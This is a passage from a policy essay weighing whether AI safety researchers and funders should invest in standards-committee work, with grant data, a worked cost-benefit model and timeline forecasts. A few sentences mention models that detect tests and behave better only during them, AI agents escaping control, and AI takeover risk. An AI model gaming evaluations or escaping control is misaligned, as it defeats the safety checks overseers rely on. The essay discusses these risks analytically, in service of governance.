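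The other two grants were for what Founders Pledge called durability. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and media work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute, whose political support had weakened. Future Matters, in Berlin, received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations. When Anthropic released its Mythos model, dozens of groups had worked out their responses separately, duplicating effort and sometimes contradicting one another.

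That reasoning also offers a fair argument for committee work, though Founders Pledge did not make it. A government can close an institute or change its priorities in a year, whereas a published standard stays in force until a committee revises or withdraws it. A funder worried about durability might therefore fund some standards work, but it would have to wait years for results. Founders Pledge was clearly choosing grants that could produce results before the next major model release.

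### Public money for European experts

The European Union pays experts directly through StandICT, the programme that supported a convenor of EN 18286. Its spring 2026 call focused on AI, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2*. An expert could receive up to €10,000 for up to nine months' work, or €5,000 for three months. Applicants had to live in an EU country or one associated with the EU's research programme, and specialists new to standards work could apply. The budget was up to €4.2 million, more than all the private grants for standards in the table, although some of it was for hosting meetings.

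Whether €10,000 is enough depends on how many hours the expert works. Nine months at five hours a week is 195 hours, so the fellowship would pay about €51 an hour. For full-time work over the same period, it would pay a little over €6 an hour. StandICT can therefore cover most of the cost of a part-time seat but almost none of the cost of a permanent representative.

One person can receive up to €50,000 over the programme's current edition, or five nine-month fellowships. An expert who won all five could fund part-time standards work for 45 months, slightly longer than EN 18286 took from request to citation.

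CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists €2,925,000 for fellowships in the programme's previous edition, over 36 months and nine calls. StandICT.eu (2024) reported that 40 fellows shared €343,024 in the fourth call, an average of about €8,600 each. Only some of them worked on AI standards, while others worked on subjects such as smart cities and the metaverse.

StandICT.eu's profiles of its fellows suggest that small sums can make a difference. Jurriaan Parie of the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, a newcomer to standards, used the money to attend four of JTC 21's working groups and the Dutch national committee. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug used hers to lead the working group on cybersecurity. Lauriane Aufrant, a scientist at the French research institute Inria, warned that the pool of experts was "not sufficient" for everything the Commission had requested, and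 began recruiting and training more. These are the fellows' own accounts, and some of them might have done the work without the money.

Private funders can still support work that StandICT doesn't. Researchers who live in the United States are not eligible for StandICT funding. The spring call followed the Commission's request under the AI Act, which concerns high-risk systems, so an expert preparing for a standard on frontier models would have found it harder to justify an application. And €10,000 is too little to persuade an employer to give up a senior engineer. A private funder could pay for full-time posts and early work on general-purpose models. It could also ask every European applicant who wants funding for a few hours a week whether StandICT would pay instead, because in that case a private grant would mostly save the EU money.

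The public programme looks likely to continue. A call for 2027 listed by CORDIS asks applicants to take account of the support that StandICT has already built for experts.

### The complaint about unwritten criteria

In June 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which had just run out of money, accused the main AI safety funders of having no written method for choosing grants. The accusation covered Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. The director was not neutral, since all five had declined to fund the group, but had relevant experience from five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties.

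In those competitions, applicants knew the scoring in advance. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. The AI safety funders, by contrast, sent rejection letters without scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's likely impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for advocacy, but did not define that bar.

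The director thought written criteria mattered more in AI governance than elsewhere because funders get so little feedback. A malaria charity can count cases, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a policy paper or a clause in a standard prevented, so grantmakers can't learn from their mistakes and may drift towards familiar work. The director argued that most grantmakers had backgrounds in research and that they mostly funded research. The same habit could lead them to overlook standards work, which produces neither papers nor new laws with anyone's name on them.

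Open Philanthropy publishes what it looks for in governance grants, including a plausible account of how the project will help, a good track record and a cost in proportion to the aims, though it weighs these "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average passes a threshold, most recently 2.9. One manager said the fund deliberately employs people with different principles and so has no universal criteria. Another once suggested measuring every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. That manager later decided that nobody could do these calculations correctly and that funders had to rely on qualitative judgement.

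Another objection was that published targets encourage applicants to chase them, so that if a funder rewards meetings with Congress, advocates will hold pointless meetings. The director answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can override the total score if it records its reasons.

Suppose a funder judged delegates by how many of their proposals a working group accepted. One delegate could get 30 proposals accepted by correcting definitions and cross-references, while a colleague who spent two years defending one strong requirement would be credited with only one. The count would reward the wrong person, and a funder who knew little about committees might not notice.

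A grantmaker can write down its questions without scoring the answers. It could ask which draft the applicant wants to change, when that draft closes to changes, whether frontier developers will have to follow it, and who would do the work if the applicant didn't. Gleave's note on SaferAI has no scores, but it shows what he expected, what worried him and what he hadn't compared. Open Philanthropy may have equally good reasons for its much larger grants to BERI and CLTC, but it has published so little of them that other funders can't learn from its experience, and applicants can't tell whether a plan to sit on a committee has any chance of being funded.

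### When money is easier to find than people

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $5.4 million in 2020 and expected to distribute $34.9 million in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Funding could grow much more if employees of the AI companies going public in 2026 become large donors, as Leicht expects.

Standards groups have not yet had more money than they could use. Gleave would have been glad to give SaferAI its next $300,000 but had less than half that amount. But the Commission's representatives and Aufrant both thought JTC 21 was short of experts. Even if donations rise sharply, the number of people who understand both frontier models and committee procedure will not rise with them for at least a few years.

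This changes the argument for paying dedicated staff. Suppose ten researchers would each spend five hours a week on standards, or 50 hours in total. If a funder hires a full-time representative for $160,000 a year, and each researcher now spends only one hour a week answering her questions, that frees 40 hours of research a week, the equivalent of one full-time researcher. A funder short of money gains little from this, because it could have hired another researcher for about the same sum. The benefit is greater when the funder can't find another good researcher at any reasonable salary, because hiring the representative adds research time that the funder couldn't have added by hiring a researcher.

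There is a saving only if the ten would otherwise have gone to the meetings. There is also none if the representative is an alignment researcher, because those are scarce, so the funder should look first among engineers like Gealy. Training such engineers would also be a sensible use of new money.

Funders could also use extra money to make longer commitments. A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, and a group that wants more support has to apply again, usually to different Recommenders. That is awkward for standards work, where a person needs 18 months to learn the procedures. Paying one representative $160,000 a year for the 41 months that EN 18286 took would cost about $547,000. The AI Standards Lab and Holtman's company received $328,000 in 2025, enough to pay a representative for two years, and $100,000 of it depended on other donors also giving.

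If Anthropic or OpenAI shareholders fund a delegate's salary, she may find it harder to persuade a committee that she is independent when it discusses rules for those companies. Donors could reduce the problem by giving through a fund that chooses the recipients itself, and the delegate could tell the committee who pays her.

More money would affect researchers' and funders' decisions differently. If evaluation groups have plenty of money but too few people, a donor could be right to pay for a standards post even though the best evaluator who applied could be right to turn it down.

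## Comparing the options, and why strategists disagree

The donor and the evaluator can both be right because the evaluator would give up more valuable work than most other people who could fill the post. A worked example shows how much this matters. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them, and readers can substitute their own.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a team spends three person-years getting a strong testing requirement into a standard. The unit of benefit is the reduction in catastrophic risk that a fully effective standard would bring. The team's expected benefit is the product of four estimates, one for each condition a standard has to meet:

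- The text has a 0.3 chance of surviving the drafting and the votes.
- The standard has a 0.5 chance of being in force in time to matter.
- The developers it covers account for 0.5 of the risk from frontier models.
- Of the safety it requires, 0.2 goes beyond what those developers would have done anyway.

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015

Three years of work therefore bring 1.5 per cent of the benefit of a fully effective standard. If AI moves faster and the chance of being in time falls to 0.1, the benefit falls to 0.3 per cent. If instead a law binds frontier developers to the standard, coverage might rise to 0.9 and the added effect to 0.4, and the benefit would be 5.4 per cent.

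The team also gives up other work it could have done. Suppose a leading safety researcher's best alternative is worth 0.01 units a year and a standards specialist's is worth 0.002. Three researcher-years then give up 0.03 units. A mixed team of 2.7 specialist-years and 0.3 researcher-years gives up 0.0084 units, with 0.0054 from the specialists and 0.003 from the researcher.

The researcher on the mixed team would average about four hours a week over three years. *Research Volunteers*, an advertisement for volunteers at a standards lab, lists two to five hours a week for reviewing contributions and five to ten for writing them. Four hours is therefore realistic if the specialists do the writing and the researcher reviews it.

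| Case | Benefit | Benefit minus cost, researcher only | Benefit minus cost, mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.015 | −0.015 | +0.0066 |
| Faster AI | 0.003 | −0.027 | −0.0054 |
| Binding law | 0.054 | +0.024 | +0.0456 |
| Faster AI and binding law | 0.0108 | −0.0192 | +0.0024 |

A leading researcher should take the seat full-time only if a law binds frontier developers and the standard has a fair chance of being ready in time. Even then, the mixed team does better. In the baseline case, her standards work would only match the value of her research if the standard were certain to be ready in time. The mixed team is worthwhile in every case except the one where AI advances faster and there is no law.

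The result depends heavily on what the researcher would otherwise do. If her other work were worth less than 0.005 a year, the full-time seat would be the better use of her time in the baseline. That could happen if companies would have done much of her research themselves, as some critics of safety research argue. This seems unlikely for a good evaluator. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview that METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. Even at two a quarter, the projects would take almost four years.

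The table gives both teams the same chance of getting the text through. A leading researcher might do better, because she would notice when a compromise had made a clause useless. To match the mixed team in the baseline, she would have to raise the chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.73, which is hard to believe of any one delegate. With a binding law she would need only 0.42. So the best argument for sending a leading researcher full-time is that the law makes the clause matter more and nobody else could defend it.

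But a binding law would also give companies more reason to fight the clause. If their opposition halved the clause's chance of survival to 0.15, the benefit with a law would fall from 0.054 to 0.027, and assigning a researcher full-time would no longer be worthwhile. The four estimates aren't independent, so raising one may mean revising the others.

The mixed team would also cost less. At the analysts' rates in Holtman's *Open positions* (2023), the AI Standards Lab's job advertisement, 2.7 specialist-years would cost about $140,000 to $197,000. Adding 0.3 years of a researcher on $160,000 a year, or $48,000, would bring the total to about $188,000 to $245,000, compared with $480,000 for three years of the researcher alone. The saving would be smaller with an experienced delegate, who would cost more than an analyst.

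### How soon dangerous systems arrive

If a European standard for general-purpose models were requested in January 2027 and moved at the pace of EN 18286, it would be cited in June 2030. Forecasters disagree about whether that would be in time. They also forecast slightly different events, so their dates give only a rough idea of how much time there is.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares several forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from spring 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast, a standard cited in June 2030 has roughly an even chance of being in time, as in the baseline. Ord's own median for AI able to transform the world is 2038, with about a one in five chance that it comes within five years. That would put the standard's chance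 of being in time at about four in five.

Others expect it sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that AI has a 60 per cent chance of automating AI research and development by the end of 2028. If dangerous systems followed quickly, a standard cited in 2030 would have at most a 40 per cent chance of being in time.

Ord's example of a long forecast comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. If that forecast is right, a standard cited in 2030 would probably be in time.

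In the worked example, this dispute matters much less to the leading researcher than to the mixed team. Even with Ord's 0.8, the benefit is 0.024, less than the 0.03 she gives up. With Clark's 0.4, it is 0.012, which is more than the 0.0084 the mixed team gives up. The mixed team stops being worthwhile if the chance of being in time falls below 0.28. Someone who shares Clark's view could easily go that low, because the 0.4 leaves out the eighteen months between the end of 2028 and the citation. Without a binding law, then, the leading researcher should decline a full-time seat whichever of these forecasts is right, while a funder considering a mixed team needs to take a view on them.

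Career advisers have also disagreed about how far to favour quick results. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) suggests that people consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", meaning the time before their work does any good. The charity thought it plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, would arrive by 2030. Its advice counts against work on a standard that takes three and a half years to develop and must then wait for a law to apply.

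Ord thinks the field may favour quick results too much. A project that needs five years to pay off, such as a book, keeps about 80 per cent of its value if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for that risk. Standards work resembles several of the slow projects on Ord's list, such as rising through a large organisation. But Ord advises against approaches that depend on the details of today's world, and a standard written around the AI Act's current articles depends on them heavily. A delegate's knowledge of how committees work would stay useful for longer than the standard itself.

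Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives researchers and funders different advice. It compares how much good a person's work would do if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, largely because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A person should therefore concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more in that scenario.

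According to the note, experienced researchers who can start at once plausibly meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't absorb large sums in a year or two. The note is rough and deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. Still, it gives a second reason, besides opportunity cost, for a funder to pay for slow work that a leading researcher should turn down.

Todd makes a similar distinction by career stage. A senior official has far more influence today than a new graduate, so the two need not plan for the same date. Someone who could contribute little to safety before 2028 loses less by spending 18 months learning committee procedure, provided her career can withstand the damage to her publication record.

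### Whether standards can move the leaders

The economics of supply chains supports Cihon's doubt that standards can influence the most advanced developers. Roberts and Ziosi describe how a dominant buyer can make its suppliers seek certification, which researchers have called the "New Walmart Effect". But a frontier developer sells to hospitals, banks, software firms and millions of individuals, and few of these customers are large enough to dictate how it tests its models. This is a reason to assume a low added effect in the worked example unless the law changes.

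Mueller (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in a law journal article that governance through standards outperforms traditional regulation in structure, use of expertise, adaptability and international reach. Mueller accepts that standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture them, but thinks careful institutional design and government support can manage both problems. If a government required frontier developers to follow a standard, that would be very strong support, and the case would resemble the binding law in the example. Mueller and Cihon may therefore disagree mostly about how much help governments will give.

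OpenAI, which Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described as largely absent from the committees, has since become more involved. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can apply. Appia is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects. Cihon had suggested that the related Joint Development Foundation host a dedicated AI safety standards body. But Cihon wanted that body's members to be people worried about alignment, whereas Appia's founders include OpenAI, which assessors would judge using Appia's criteria.

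Appia could increase the added effect of standards, because a vague clause is more effective once an auditor has a definite test for it. It could also move the important decisions out of the formal committees. If ISO requires "appropriate" testing and Appia defines what counts as appropriate, a researcher who cares about the test may have more influence at Appia than at ISO.

### Leong's objection to the 2022 post

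Chris Leong, a commenter on O'Keefe's 2022 post, thought standards might make matters worse. Leong expected that any developer able to build transformative AI safely would have to go beyond whatever a standard required, so complying with "paragraph 23 subsection d" would only distract it. In Leong's view, standards could also slow the most responsible developers and let one that ignored the standards build transformative AI first.

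A commenter who worked on standards replied that common rules had made the web possible, and that phones, where two companies dominate, had suffered from the lack of them. The commenter added that large AI developers would be under public scrutiny and would want to be seen taking part. Leong did not think the comparison helped, since the web's protocols had led to many security flaws that engineers had to patch afterwards. The commenter then gave the example of encryption, where several messaging services use the same well-tested protocol, and someone usually fixes a weakness quickly because so many people depend on it. Leong agreed that standards could help with security, which is a more ordinary problem, but still expected them to distract from alignment.

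Another reader shared the worry but listed ways standards could help even if they don't solve alignment. They could direct research towards understanding models' internal workings, give international inspectors something to check, and limit how quickly an AI agent could escape control, for example through rules on internet access. Limiting escape looks more important after the Hugging Face attack, and isolating a computer system is the kind of security problem where Leong accepted that standards might help.

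The race objection depends on who has to comply. In its summary of Cihon's 2019 report, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, argued that standards can make competition between developers less dangerous by providing ground rules, but this works only if careless developers follow them too. A demanding voluntary standard would burden the companies that chose to adopt it, as Leong feared, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. A law that binds every company selling in a large market removes most of this problem, though a developer could still build a dangerous model for its own use.

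Leong's two complaints are also unlikely to both apply strongly to the same standard. Committees tend to drop clauses that cost companies money, so the most likely result is a mild standard that does little to slow anyone down or protect anyone. Safety staff at companies would still have to spend some time on it, and Leong is right to count that against it.

Other readers of the post raised practical problems. Cihon asked whether safety experts supported the practices O'Keefe wanted to standardise, and proposed a regular survey of which ones were mature enough. The survey would have been inexpensive and would have helped committee members decide which practices to push for. Another reader asked what an AI version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only during them, and a model that behaves better during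 tests would defeat a safety standard in the same way.

Another complaint was about access, because many standards cost hundreds of dollars each. More than 22,000 people had signed a petition asking the Australian parliament for free or affordable access to standards, including those the law makes compulsory. Outsiders who can't afford a standard can't easily check a company's claim to follow it.

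### Whether early text hardens

Someone who thinks a standard's early wording will last has a reason to join a committee now, even if the standard won't matter until the 2030s. 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that people had a window to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. This conflicts slightly with its advice to favour work that produces results quickly, since the benefits of setting a norm early may take years to appear.

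*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes the strongest claim about hardening, which is that standards, certification and assurance cannot be added once companies' own practices have become entrenched. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, is more cautious. It finds that early choices about technology and governance can have lasting effects, and uses the origins of the internet as an example.

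*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives a reason to doubt that detailed standards will last. AI's abilities change significantly every few months, so drafters must either revise specific requirements at that pace or use phrases such as "best practices", which give users and auditors little information. The paper still describes a credible standard as achievable. But if drafters do face that choice, whatever lasts from early standards will mostly be too general to restrict anyone.

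Scope and definitions are probably the exception. The draft European risk management standard counts intentional misuse as foreseeable and lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither choice depends on a particular model, and both will be hard for a later committee to reverse once companies have built their procedures around them. A researcher who expects standards to harden should therefore worry more about a standard's scope and definitions than about its list of tests.

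The history of the internet also shows that early committee text can lose to a rival. ISO backed a set of networking standards called OSI, but engineers adopted TCP/IP, which came from a faster and more open process. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* uses the episode to argue that standards bodies should speed up. One of O'Keefe's readers drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a committee in a hurry may standardise the wrong thing. In either case, the text that became the standard was the one people used. For frontier AI, that may be the Code of Practice or the criteria that the first Illinois auditors adopt.

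In the worked example, this dispute affects when to join more than whether to. Suppose that waiting until 2029 cuts the text's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.1, because others will have settled the structure by then. The baseline benefit then falls from 0.015 to 0.005, and the mixed team is no longer worthwhile. If early text stays easy to change, waiting does little harm, and the team would know more about which laws had passed when it started.

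### Whether someone competent would take the seat anyway

The baseline assumes that nobody else would have got the requirement through. Suppose instead that it had a 0.2 chance of surviving without the team. The team then adds only 0.1, and its benefit falls to 0.005 in the baseline and 0.018 with a binding law, so the mixed team is worthwhile only with the law. Of the disputed numbers in the example, this chance is the easiest for a researcher to investigate, because she can ask the committee who else is working on the clause.

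Government AI safety institutes are the most likely substitutes for safety researchers in standards work, for the reasons given in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, but their links with the standards committees are weak. Independent academics may not fill the gap either. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for these academics and for participants from poorer countries, because few existed.

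A fellow writing on StandICT.eu reports that comments in the public enquiry on logging came overwhelmingly from a few large member states. The fellow warns that if only organisations with compliance departments take part, the requirements will assume that every company has one. The article encourages readers to apply for the programme's funding, so it naturally stresses the gaps. It is good evidence that small firms are missing, but it doesn't show that the committees lack people who understand frontier models. Those experts may be missing too, because their employers have little interest in the committees.

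The answer will often depend on which clauses of a standard the researcher works on. Plenty of engineers could write a sound rule about keeping logs, so a safety researcher adds little by doing it. Far fewer could explain how a model might recognise a test, or why a result from one reasoning setting doesn't carry over to another. A researcher who spends most of her committee time on clauses like the logging rule is easy to replace, even if the committee badly needs her for the more specialised ones.

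A researcher who discounts the value of standards work because someone else might have filled her seat has to discount her own research in the same way. If another evaluator would have run her study six months later, taking the seat delays the study by only six months. People who apply the discount only to standards work will reject it too often.

### Whether taking part lends credit to weak standards

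Some people think safety researchers do harm by joining a process that industry controls. One notable critic is Bryson, who co-wrote a widely cited 2017 article on standards for the ethical design of AI. By the time of *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (2023), Bryson was concerned that standards too often served regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

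Mueller accepts that capture is a danger but thinks governments can manage it. Speeding up standards could make that harder. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO and IEC's faster procedures, which let outside organisations submit finished specifications, also reduce the scrutiny that might catch a company writing its own rules. Safety researchers who push for faster standards may therefore end up supporting the procedures that companies can most easily exploit.

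It is less clear that one researcher's presence makes a weak standard more respectable, since standards don't name their authors and a citation by the Commission would carry the same legal weight without her. The risk is greater when a safety organisation announces its role in a standard and a busy legislator takes that as approval, or when her skill gets the Commission to accept a text it would otherwise have sent back.

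The worked example leaves out harm. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the team's involvement helps a weak standard displace a better rule, and this would do 0.1 units of damage, the expected harm is 0.005. That cuts the mixed team's baseline gain from 0.0066 to 0.0016. If the chance is 10 per cent, the gain becomes a loss. People who think standards work is harmless and people who think it makes industry's preferences look like neutral rules could therefore agree about everything else in the table and still reach opposite conclusions.

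A delegate can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which clauses the standard must keep for her to support it. If the committee drops them, she can explain publicly what is missing once the draft is open for comment. An organisation that depends on its committee roles for influence or funding will find it harder to object, so a funder should want to know whether a grantee would be willing to give up those roles.

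### Why a field might want a few people on standards

Forethought's essay on timelines argues that people working on the same problem should consider the full set of projects as well as their own contributions. Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so the field should do some work that will help soon and some that will help only if there is more time. A field of hundreds of people can divide its work this way more easily than a single researcher can. Ord worries that the field may already be assuming an early date instead of just preparing for the possibility of one.

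Standards work can be the wrong choice for most researchers and still be worth doing for a few. If every good researcher rightly turns down a committee seat, nobody will know the procedures when the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models or a legislature makes one binding. The field can't fix that quickly, because newcomers need a long time to learn the procedures. But if AI moves faster than expected, specialists can quickly leave the committee for other work, having lost only the time already spent.

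The chance of a binding law strengthens the case for keeping a small team in place. If that chance is 20 per cent and the other baseline numbers are unchanged, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.015 plus 0.2 × 0.054, or 0.0228. This is well above the 0.0084 that the mixed team gives up by not doing other work. For a full-time leading researcher, the chance of a law would have to reach about 38 per cent before joining was worthwhile, or about 90 per cent if faster AI were as likely as the baseline pace. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the example, yet one should join now while the other should wait for news of legislation from Congress or the EU.

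The same reasoning limits how many people the field should send. The first team adds the most because it starts from nothing. Suppose a second team would raise the same clause's chance of survival only from 0.3 to 0.4. In the baseline, that would add 0.005, less than the 0.0084 given up from the team's other work, so the second team should work on something else. With a binding law, it would add 0.018, so sending it would be worthwhile.
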